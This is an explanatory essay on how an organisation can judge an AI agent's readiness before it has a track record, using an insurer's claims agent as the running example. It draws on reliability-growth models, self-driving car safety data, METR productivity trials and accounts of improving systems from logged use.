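# Judging whether an AI system is ready for enterprise rollout before it has a track record

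## What it means to judge an AI system without a track record

Organisations normally look at a record of past performance, but they often have to decide whether to use an AI system when that record is very short or does not exist. They then have to rely on tests, the vendor's own reports and a guess about how the system will change. Some people hold that nobody should judge such a system yet, because it will improve with use.

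Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 customer claims a month. Its claims handlers check each claim against the customer's policy, then pay it, refuse it or ask for more documents. A vendor offers an AI agent that would do all of this, including sending the payment. The agent did well in the vendor's demonstration but has never handled one of this insurer's claims. An error rate of 1% would mean 100 mishandled claims a month, and 5% would mean 500. The insurer must decide which claims, if any, the agent may handle and under how much supervision.

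Real insurers have automated part of the claims process. By February 2026, Travelers, a large American insurer, was using an assistant built on OpenAI's models to answer calls from customers filing car damage claims, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026). It answers questions about the policy and guides callers through submitting a claim, which is a narrower job than deciding the claim. An industry figure quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *How agentic AI is rewiring insurance for 2026* did not expect AI agents to decide claims completely without human oversight in the foreseeable future.

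### Model, agent and complete system

A model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, takes in text or images and produces text. By itself it cannot look up a policy or send money. An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The US standards agency NIST uses roughly this definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent as at least one generative model with scaffolding software that gives it tools for taking actions at its own discretion. Engineers call that software the scaffold or the harness. It gives the model instructions and documents, carries out the actions the model proposes, returns the results and error messages, and stops the run. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues write an agent as H[M], a harness H running a model M.

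The complete system is everything the insurer would switch on, including the agent, its connection to the policy records and payment software, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and any cap on the sums it may pay. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes the model as the "core engine" and the system as the finished product around it.

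The insurer needs to judge the complete system, because that is what customers deal with. Good scores for the parts are a poor substitute for testing the whole. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes an older example, smart glasses that help blind children locate and identify the people around them. The developers combined a state-of-the-art model for finding people in an image with a face-recognition algorithm that had earlier scored above 90%. The combined system recognised 10% of the people in realistic footage, where they did not always face the camera.

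The harness alone can make a large difference to how many tasks an agent solves. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in several harnesses on the same three sets of tasks. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands and 19 in one called PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI, so a buyer comparing the two models would have picked a different winner depending on the harness. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, so the 17-task gap between Claude's own two scores is probably the firmer finding. The model maker's own harness is not necessarily the best choice either, since GPT did not get its best score in OpenAI's Codex on any of the three task sets.

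The reasons a model fails a task are often mundane. The OpenHands harness ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. On one task, the model Kimi K3 finished its design but then issued the same malformed edit command four times, so OpenHands ended the run before the model had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

Vendors' brochures usually quote a benchmark score under the model's name. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects that readers treat this score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress and a property of the agent they are about to deploy, although it came from one model running in one harness. In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own.

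The size of the effect varies. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models rank across different harnesses, with estimates ranging from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. It also found that a harness can change which tasks an agent solves without raising the overall score, so two systems with the same average could fail different groups of the insurer's customers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that evaluators from several countries agree they should test systems as well as models, but have not settled how best to do it.

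### Fixed versions and learning systems

Anyone judging a system also has to specify which version they mean. A fixed version is one exact combination of model, instructions, tools and settings that nobody changes during testing or use. Model vendors can keep part of this combination fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to never updating the weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) or the configuration behind an existing model ID; an improved model gets a new ID. However, Anthropic warns that the infrastructure around the model, such as its safety classifiers, can still change and occasionally shifts behaviour slightly. The insurer's own staff can also rewrite the agent's instructions, which creates a new version even though the model ID stays the same.

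A fixed version of an AI system does not improve with use, so after 100,000 claims it is no better at the next one than it was at the first. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that products that appear to remember their users keep notes in a separate database for the model to consult, while the weights stay as they were at release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the AI governance group Oxford Martin AIGI, gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that makes the same mistake after a hundred corrections. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* observes that a deployed system may accumulate logs and documents and still be no better on day 500 than on day one.

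A learning system is one whose behaviour changes because of data from its own use. The change may be automatic, as when an agent writes notes on finished claims and consults them on later ones. It may also go through people, as when the vendor's engineers read the claims that went wrong, revise the instructions and issue a new version. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, separates two stages of this process. In the learning stage, new data show how the behaviour should change. In the updating stage, the developer deploys the changed version, and users benefit only after that. A learning system is therefore a series of fixed versions, with updates that might come every quarter or, where the agent keeps its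 own notes, after every claim.

When an update goes wrong, the fix depends on where the system stored it. Someone can delete a bad note, but, as Oxford Martin AIGI points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

The FDA's paper called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result every time for the same input. Most agents would fail that test even if nobody changed them, because their behaviour varies from run to run, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes. "Fixed" therefore means that the version's components stay the same, though it can still handle the same claim differently from one day to the next.

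The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a device maker can have a plan of future changes authorised in advance. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the plan lists specific, limited and verifiable changes and states whether each is automatic or manual, and a change outside the plan needs a new submission. The guidance is nonbinding and covers only medical devices, so it does not apply to an insurer. It is still a useful model for approving a learning system, because the approval covers the version under review and a list of named changes, and is not based on a general expectation that the system will improve.

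### Three questions that people run together

Discussions of new AI systems tend to shift between three questions: how good the current fixed version is, how good its successors will be, and whether the organisation should release it, meaning let it do real work. Evidence that answers one question may be of little use in answering the others.

Present quality is mostly reliability, meaning the probability that the system correctly handles a case drawn from the intended work under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a figure of 97% on small motor claims with complete paperwork is weak evidence about disputed flood damage. Correctness depends on what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. A normal finish is also weak evidence of success because,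 as Zhang and colleagues point out, a run can end normally without solving the task. For example, an agent could close a claim normally but pay the wrong amount.

The most direct evidence of reliability is deployment experience, the record of a system doing real work for real users, with known outcomes. An agent that has processed 50,000 claims elsewhere has little deployment experience in this sense if nobody checked its decisions. A new agent has none, so an insurer has to rely on tests. It needs held-out cases, which are test cases that nobody uses to build, tune or choose the system. If the insurer tries five agents on the same 300 old claims and chooses the top scorer, some of the winner's margin is probably luck, and the insurer needs fresh claims to find out how much.

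A reliability figure also needs a baseline, usually the performance of the people or software now doing the work. Singapore AISI suggests comparing the system with human performance, earlier versions of the system or similar products when an absolute threshold is hard to define. Whether a 3% error rate would be an improvement for the insurer depends on how often its claims handlers make mistakes, which the insurer may never have measured.

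Any claim about how good a system's successors will be is a forecast. There is good reason to expect progress in general. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to over 80% on one well-known programming benchmark within a year. But those scores come from a succession of models, and progress across the field does not guarantee that the next version of one product will handle one insurer's claims better. A new model can even make an existing agent worse. On Li and colleagues' command-line tasks, replacing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5 in PI would have cut a team's success rate from 60% to 30%.

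Suppose the insurer runs the agent on 400 held-out claims and it mishandles 48 of them, or 12%. The vendor replies that it is too early to judge, since the product is six months old and improving quickly. But the insurer can already judge the version on offer, and customers whose claims go to it next month should expect errors at about that rate, whatever the vendor ships later. The vendor may well be right about next year's version, which does not exist yet and cannot be tested. It could also be too early to judge the present version if the insurer had tried it on only ten claims, but then the insurer would need more test claims, and waiting for a successor would not supply them.

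Neither a measurement nor a forecast is enough on its own to decide whether to release an AI system. *READY or Not* (2026), an evaluation framework from Scale AI and two academic partners, notes that an agent can do well on benchmarks and still be unsuitable for deployment. It assesses whether the agent reaches a required level of reliability with an acceptable amount of human oversight and at an acceptable cost. Cost and reliability both depend on the whole system, not just the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per command-line task in one harness and $19.94 in another, where it also scored lower.

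Deciding whether an agent is ready includes deciding how much it may do unsupervised. *CAGE-1* (2026), a governance scheme for company agents, defines five levels of autonomy. At Level 0 the agent stays in a sandbox, cut off from live systems and sensitive data. At Level 1 it may find and summarise approved information, such as a claim file for a claims handler. At Level 2 it prepares an action, such as a payment, and a person approves it. At Level 3 it carries out limited actions within a defined authority, perhaps only on small claims. At Level 4 it runs whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring and periodic review. *CAGE-1* advises most companies to begin at Levels 1 and 2. An agent that makes mistakes on 12% of claims might be worth having at Level 1 but unacceptable at Level 4.

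Maturity here means how far the evidence supports using a system for a stated job at a stated level of autonomy. The trade press uses the word more loosely, often about a whole industry's progress with AI. In the narrower sense, a month-old product is mature enough to summarise claims if it has good test results on that job, while a three-year-old product that nobody has tested on deciding claims is still immature for that use.

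### Release early, or establish reliability first

One position is to release early and learn from real-world use, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls iterative deployment. On this view, AI progresses through a continuous series of systems, and developers learn how to make the next one safe and useful by deploying the current one, because theory and laboratory tests cannot anticipate every problem. Gradual release also gives people time to adapt. OpenAI is describing its own general-purpose models, which it also tests before release, and it limits who gets access where risks are high. An insurer that took the same view would soon give the agent some live claims and use what went wrong to improve it.

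The opposite position is to establish reliability first. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that a company should release an agent only on evidence the company can break down and inspect, and must be able to block the release when a mandatory control fails. A good average should not hide unsafe tool use or the lack of anyone responsible for the agent. On this view, the insurer would set its conditions, test the agent against them, and keep it away from customers until it passed.

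The disagreement arises from a dilemma. The best evidence of how an agent handles live claims comes from live claims, but every live claim belongs to a customer. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that benchmarks may miss failures specific to real use and that laboratory evaluation alone cannot fully represent performance in changing, real-world settings. The insurer would learn most from the claims that the agent wrongly refused or wrongly paid. If the agent's true error rate were 5% and it took on all the claims at once, with nobody checking its decisions, it would make about 500 such errors in the first month while the insurer was finding out that rate.

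## Whether early performance understates later reliability

The vendor in the insurer's case said it was too early to judge an improving product. Spelled out in full, that argument has four premises:

1. A new system becomes more reliable with use, because people find its failures and fix them.
2. The improvement is so large and so quick that the first results are a poor guide to later ones.
3. The improvement comes only from real use, so longer testing cannot replace it.
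4. An organisation loses more by turning away a system that would have become good than by putting up with its early mistakes.

On this view, the organisation should put the system to work now and judge it later. People who build such systems have held parts of this view. In January 2020 John Krafcik, then chief executive of the self-driving car company Waymo, told Fortune (2020) that a developer needs a lot of real-world experience and that "there's no way to avoid that."

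Each of the four premises is true of some systems, but the conclusion follows only if all four are true of the same system. Engineers have been studying how fast failure rates fall since the 1960s, and their work helps in assessing the first two premises. The best evidence on whether a system needs real use to improve, and on what is lost by waiting, comes from self-driving cars.

### How quickly failure rates fall

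Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and fix its failures. The standard formula goes back to J. T. Duane, who in 1964 was studying development tests of complex aircraft accessories, according to the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015). As NIST's *Duane plots* explains, he divided the test time so far by the number of failures so far and plotted the result against test time on logarithmic scales. The points tended to fall on a straight line, and engineers in many industries have since seen the same pattern. Written as a failure rate, the line is:

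cumulative failure rate = K × T⁻ᵃ

T is the amount of use so far, in hours, miles or claims, and the cumulative failure rate is the number of failures so far divided by T. K sets the starting level. The exponent a is how fast the rate falls: at a = 0 it never changes, and at a = 0.5 it halves each time T quadruples.

The insurer would care more about the current failure rate, meaning the chance that the agent mishandles the next claim. The number of failures so far is the cumulative rate times T, or K × T¹⁻ᵃ, and the current rate is the speed at which that total grows (its derivative):

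current failure rate = (1 − a) × K × T⁻ᵃ

The current failure rate is therefore always (1 − a) times the cumulative rate, as ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* also derives. With a = 0.4, it is only 60% of the cumulative rate. The vendor has a fair point, because an improving system's record includes failures that engineers have since fixed, and averaging over the whole record makes the system look worse than it now is.

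Suppose the agent mishandles 50 of its first 1,000 claims, a cumulative rate of 5%. Ten times as much use multiplies that rate by 10⁻ᵃ. If a = 0.4, the multiplier is about 0.40, so the cumulative rate after 10,000 claims is 2.0% and the current rate is 60% of that, or 1.2%. If a = 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.79, so the cumulative rate is 4.0% and the current rate is 90% of that, or 3.6%.

| | a = 0.4 | a = 0.1 | a = 0 |
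|---|---|---|---|
| Current failure rate after 1,000 claims | 3.0% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| Current failure rate after 10,000 claims | 1.2% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Total failures in the first 10,000 claims | 199 | 397 | 500 |

At 10,000 claims a month, the insurer would then be looking at about 120 mishandled claims a month or about 360, depending on a.

The insurer can learn very little about the improvement slope, a, from the first 1,000 claims. With a = 0.4, about 33 of the 50 mistakes should fall in the first 500 claims and 17 in the next 500. With a = 0.1, the split should be about 27 and 23. If the insurer saw 30 and 20, both values would fit about equally well, and a system that was not improving would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in ten. NIST's worked example has the same weakness. A product failed eight times in a 1,500-hour test, and the fitted slope of 0.437 implies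 that by the end it was running 333 hours between failures, against an average of 187 over the whole test. But because there were only eight failures, the standard 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, which includes zero, or no improvement.

An error in *a* matters more when the target is strict. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the same kind of formula to self-driving cars. In its illustrative example, a car needs about 4 trillion miles to reach a very low failure rate if *a* is 0.5, and about 10²¹ miles if *a* is 0.3.

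NIST gives a rule of thumb that the slope a lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in virtually all reliability improvement tests, and describes a test that achieves 0.3 as minimally effective. A vendor could cite this range to argue that a is rarely as low as 0.1, but the range comes from organised programmes in which engineers work on the failures. The National Research Council describes the US Department of Defense's cycle of test, analyse and fix. Engineers run the system, trace each failure to its root cause and change the design, then test again to check that the change worked and did not introduce a new fault. Use alone involves none of these steps, so a is zero if the vendor never sees the insurer's mishandled claims, or sees them and changes nothing.

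Improvement tends to slow down even with steady fixing, because common faults, which help most when fixed, show up early, while a rare fault may take months to appear. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones looked at 14 sets of failure data, most of them from US military handbooks. In nine of them, the failure rate fell early and then stayed roughly flat, and the early fall lasted only about six failures on average. Four sets showed no reliability growth, and their failure rates ended at two to five times the starting level. These comparisons are rough. In the one set Jones prints in detail, the starting rate depends on the timing of a single failure, so luck probably accounts for some of the growth and some of the decline. Still, if the flattening is real, a straight-line projection from an agent's first 1,000 claims would overestimate the improvement over the next 9,000.

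Reliability gains made under one set of conditions also may not carry over to another. In the National Research Council's example, engineers test a system in the cold, fix what breaks and then test it in the heat, where it may be less reliable even though it has fewer faults. Similarly, a year of fixes on small motor claims might do little to improve the agent's handling of flood damage.

### What waiting costs

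The best-known case for early release is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report on self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND. They compared allowing the cars on sale once they are slightly safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and in most it also saved more in the near term. RAND summarises the results in *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

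RAND's article compares two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020. They improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

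A small part of the advantage of early release does not depend on learning, because cars that are 10% safer prevent deaths from the first day even if they never improve. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven every mile that year, they would have prevented about 3,700 of those deaths. At that rate, they would save 185,000 lives over fifty years, far fewer than the 580,000 that waiting saves. Growing traffic would raise the figure, but the cars would take decades to replace human drivers, which would lower it. So waiting would save more lives if the cars did not improve after release and could still become nearly perfect by 2040 without being released early.

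RAND's result therefore depends on the assumption that cars improve as they drive more miles. RAND states this openly, explaining that the cars' algorithms learn largely from experience of different roads and conditions, which a small test fleet gathers slowly. The assumption may well be true, but RAND also says that the model does not predict how fast safety will change. The user supplies that rate, and the model calculates the number of deaths. Kalra and Groves considered conditions in which cars improve quickly without wide release and the two policies could end with similar numbers of deaths, but they thought those conditions implausible.

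They are much more plausible for office work. A test car can drive only so many miles a day, whereas an insurer may have hundreds of thousands of old claims on file that an agent could work through in a few days with no customer waiting for the result.

The early cars in RAND's study are also already safer than the human drivers they replace, so the result doesn't support releasing a system that is worse than the people it would replace in the hope that it will catch up. To use the same argument, the insurer would first need to know that the agent made fewer mistakes than its claims handlers.

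Kalra herself warned that even a relatively safe car could cause a crash that led to a major backlash, and that this "could grind the industry to a halt", possibly with the greatest loss of life over time. She thought cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. She added that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety before it was in wide use. An earlier RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, had estimated that test driving alone could take hundreds of millions of miles.

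### What happened on the road

Nobody sold driverless cars to consumers in 2020, but on 8 October that year Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. This was not an early release in the vendor's sense, because Waymo's cars had already driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, only 74,000 of them without a human driver (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). That is about 270 supervised miles for every driverless one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports 6.1 million miles with trained operators in the Phoenix area in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles there between January 2019 and September 2020.

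Waymo moved into each new area in steps. Its staff first drove the cars themselves, then let the software drive with a trained operator ready to take over. Waymo removed the operator only after formally deciding that a particular configuration was ready for a particular use. It also based that decision on evidence from simulation and closed test tracks. Even then, it first offered driverless rides only to early riders who had signed confidentiality agreements. Waymo (2020) says these rides had made up 5 to 10% of its total that year.

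Krafcik may have been right that a self-driving car needs real-world experience, but Waymo gathered almost all of its early experience with a trained person in the driver's seat. An insurer could similarly have the agent prepare decisions on live claims while a claims handler checks each one before it reaches the customer.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published an outside check on the results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor crashes, while human drivers often don't report them, so the researchers kept only the company-reported crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

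The crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though on a small sample. The ranking depends on the measure, however. Waymo's own figures for crashes with injuries show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%).

It is harder to tell whether the cars became safer as they drove more miles without a driver. Kusano et al. (2023) measured injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports Waymo's estimate at 96 million miles, and Waymo (2026) gives one at 170 million. Waymo's latest figures run to June 2026.

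| Driverless miles so far | Injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% |
| 96 million | not given | not given | 80% |
| 170 million | not given | not given | 82% |
| 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Mileage grew 38-fold between the first row and the last, but the cumulative crash rate hardly changed. If the cars had followed Duane's formula with a = 0.3, the rate would have fallen by about two-thirds, to 0.2 crashes per million miles.

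This is weaker evidence against improvement than it looks. The 2023 rate comes from about four crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.4. Waymo has also expanded to new cities, and it now adjusts the human benchmark to the streets its cars use. Outsiders cannot track a single software version because Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It says that splitting them would make the statistics too weak.

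Waymo's most recent miles look slightly better than its earlier ones. Its figures through March 2026 show 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 220.6 million miles. If the company did not revise those earlier counts, its cars had about 26 injury crashes in the 51 million miles they drove over the next three months, or 0.5 per million. Most of that drop probably reflects easier driving, because the human benchmark also fell, from about 3.9 to 3.2 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was about 84% below the human benchmark for the newer miles, compared with 82% through March.

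Waymo's cars were probably already much safer than human drivers when they first drove alone, and they have stayed that way as the service has grown. Continued fixes may have kept them as safe on new and sometimes harder streets, but the published figures cannot separate the effect of the fixes from that of the streets. Either way, passengers did not go through a long unsafe period early on.

The wider industry figures are no clearer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked at incidents per mile for all the companies that reported self-driving mileage in California from 2020 to 2024. The rate fell steeply enough to matter if the trend was real, but the trend was not statistically significant because there were only about 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles.

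Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco at about the same time as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile there than Waymo's. The comparison was tentative because Cruise had reported only about 750,000 driverless miles and Waymo about a million.

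In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. What Kalra feared had happened to Cruise, although Waymo kept operating. Cruise's decision to release its cars when it did was part of the reason they never drove the additional miles that might have improved them.

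Failures like this tend to drop out of the evidence. IIHS counted 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles of the kind normally reported to the police, but it could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it had mileage only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that crash-rate studies cover only the operators that publish their mileage. Most of what the public knows about how driverless cars perform over time therefore comes from the company that succeeded. Evidence about office software is skewed in the same way, since a vendor's case studies feature customers who kept the product, and a company that abandoned it after three months has little reason to publish its error rate.

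### A reversal in software development

Two trials by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, seem to be the vendor's best evidence that early performance understates later reliability. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), used real tasks from live open-source projects. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

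*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with the latest tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that with AI, tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

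Dismissing AI coding tools in the summer of 2025 seems to have been premature, although at least three things changed between the trials and only some of them fit the vendor's argument.

The tools were different, since many open-source developers took up coding agents during 2025, such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task by themselves. The returning developers also had months more practice with AI. The newcomers' smaller gain might be a sign that practice matters, but it is a weak one because the two intervals overlap and the newcomers worked on a more varied set of projects.

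The people and tasks in the trial had changed too. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR thinks the trial probably understates the benefit of AI, since the missing people and tasks were the ones likely to gain most. It believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

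One way to isolate the effect of a better model is to keep everything else the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned participants to an older model, Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Neither model had learned anything from the participants' work.

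To measure the effect of practice, an experimenter would have to follow the same people on comparable tasks while keeping the model the same. Neither of METR's developer trials did that.

A company that waits misses only some kinds of improvement. One that turned down the early-2025 tools would probably have been right about them, and it could have bought the late-2025 tools on release without having put up with the earlier ones' mistakes. It would still have missed the practice its staff would have gained and any fixes the vendor would have made for its particular work. The insurer should therefore ask which kind of improvement the vendor is promising. If most of it will come from the next model, the insurer has reason to test again when that model arrives. The gain in reliability may be smaller than the headline scores suggest, since researchers at Princeton have found that agents' reliability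 lags behind their accuracy.

### When first results are too good

The vendor's argument also takes for granted that early results err on the low side. They can just as easily flatter a system.

Early performance can overstate later reliability when the sample is small. Victor, Kusano and colleagues report in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system* that Waymo's first million driverless miles produced no reported injuries. At the rate Waymo has recorded since, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a first million without any would happen about half the time. Likewise, an agent with a 5% error rate would get its first 20 claims right about 36% of the time.

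Test conditions can also be easier than real ones. The National Research Council warns that early laboratory tests can suggest much longer times between failures than later field tests. The Department of Defense plans for this. In one typical plan, engineers aim for 90 hours between failures by the end of development testing because they expect only 81 once realistic operational testing begins. Office pilots often have the same bias. The insurer would sensibly start the agent on small claims with complete paperwork, and the error rate would probably rise when the agent moved on to harder claims, even if the vendor had been fixing faults the whole time.

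Early testing is useful whether the first results overstate or understate later reliability, because it finds faults before release. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* that real-world performance can be measured before people are harmed. Developers can deal with a risk more thoroughly and at lower cost if they find it before release. Drug companies, for example, test in stages before they give a new drug to vulnerable patients, and aircraft makers use simulations before anyone flies.

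Duane's own data also weaken the claim that only real use brings improvement, because they came from development tests, in which engineers found and fixed faults before customers depended on the product. If the agent mishandles 48 of 400 old claims, the vendor can trace the causes, change the agent and test it on a fresh set. Some of the improvement the vendor expects from live use could come this way, before the agent has underpaid anyone.

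Weidinger and colleagues say that developers must also monitor a system after release, because some harms arise only from complicated interactions at the point of use and are nearly impossible to foresee. They give the example of COVID-19 vaccines, where reports to an American incident database helped to reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. This worked because people reported what had gone wrong and the authorities acted on the reports. An insurer that expected live use to improve its agent would also need people to report failures and someone to act on those reports.

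## How trial and error in use improves a system

Suppose the insurer's agent pays a storm claim in full when it should have subtracted the excess, the part of a loss that the customer bears. The mistake could improve the agent in four ways. An engineer could read the case and correct the agent's instructions. The vendor could add the corrected case to the model's training data. If a claims handler reversed the payment, a training algorithm could use that reversal to make similar overpayments less likely. Or the agent could write a note about the excess and look it up on the next storm claim. These routes differ in how fast they work, how much data they need and who keeps the benefit.

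### People read the failures

The simplest method needs only a record of each run: the conversation, the documents the agent looked up and the actions it took. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes how Nurture Boss, which makes an AI assistant for the apartment industry, used such records. Its team built a simple viewer with a space for notes beside each conversation. After taking notes on dozens of conversations, the team found that the assistant failed 66% of the time when users gave dates in phrases such as "two weeks from now". The team sorted these failures into types and wrote tests for them, and the success rate on dates went from 33% to 95%. Husain advises companies on this kind of work and does not say how many cases the figures are based on, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement.

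Three kinds of problem caused more than 60% of the failures at Nurture Boss, so a few fixes improved the system a lot. Later fixes will probably improve it less.

One way to improve a system in use is to change its instructions, tools or documents, and a team can release a new version within days or weeks. An insurer that can edit the agent's instructions can do this work itself and keep the result. If only the vendor can edit them, the insurer has to wait for the vendor, whose other customers may get the same fix.

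### Logged cases become training data

In the second route, people label real cases and the developer retrains the model on them. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Airbnb with 40 support staff who answered American customers by message. The AI system suggested two replies to each message. Staff recorded which they preferred, whether they used it and why, whether the system had found relevant documents, and what knowledge was missing. They labelled more than 5,000 cases, about 11 a day each, alongside their normal work.

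Airbnb then retrained the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. An update had previously taken three months, because separate annotators worked through old logs and simulated cases. With labels from live work, it took weeks. The company also measured how much it could have gained from the old method alone:

| | Before | Trained on past records and simulations | Trained on live cases |
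|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Share of relevant documents found | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Relevance of the top eight documents | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

The old method produced between 41% and 70% of the improvement, depending on the measure. The true share may be higher, because the test cases came from the live programme and so probably favoured the models trained on it. This is direct evidence against the vendor's premise that improvement comes only from real use, although live cases added some improvement on every measure.

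Retraining can also leave most complaints unaddressed. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA's 30,000 employees. Users gave 495 answers a thumbs-down in its first three months. In 26 of these cases, the system had sent the question to the wrong specialist component, such as sending a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays. In about another 3%, it had reworded the question badly. NVIDIA trained small models to fix both steps, but these errors accounted for only about 8% of the complaints. The clearest gain was in cost and speed, since the new routing model was a tenth of the size of the old one and responded 70% faster, with 96% accuracy.

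NVIDIA and Airbnb kept all the benefit because they were improving systems for their own use. An insurer that buys its agent from a vendor would give that vendor its labelled claims. The vendor would own the retrained model and could sell it to the insurer's competitors unless the contract prevented it.

### Training on what users accept

Reinforcement learning trains a model without labels. The model tries different actions, a formula gives each one a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Users' ordinary behaviour can supply the score.

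Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published its own accounts of doing this. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is:

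0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

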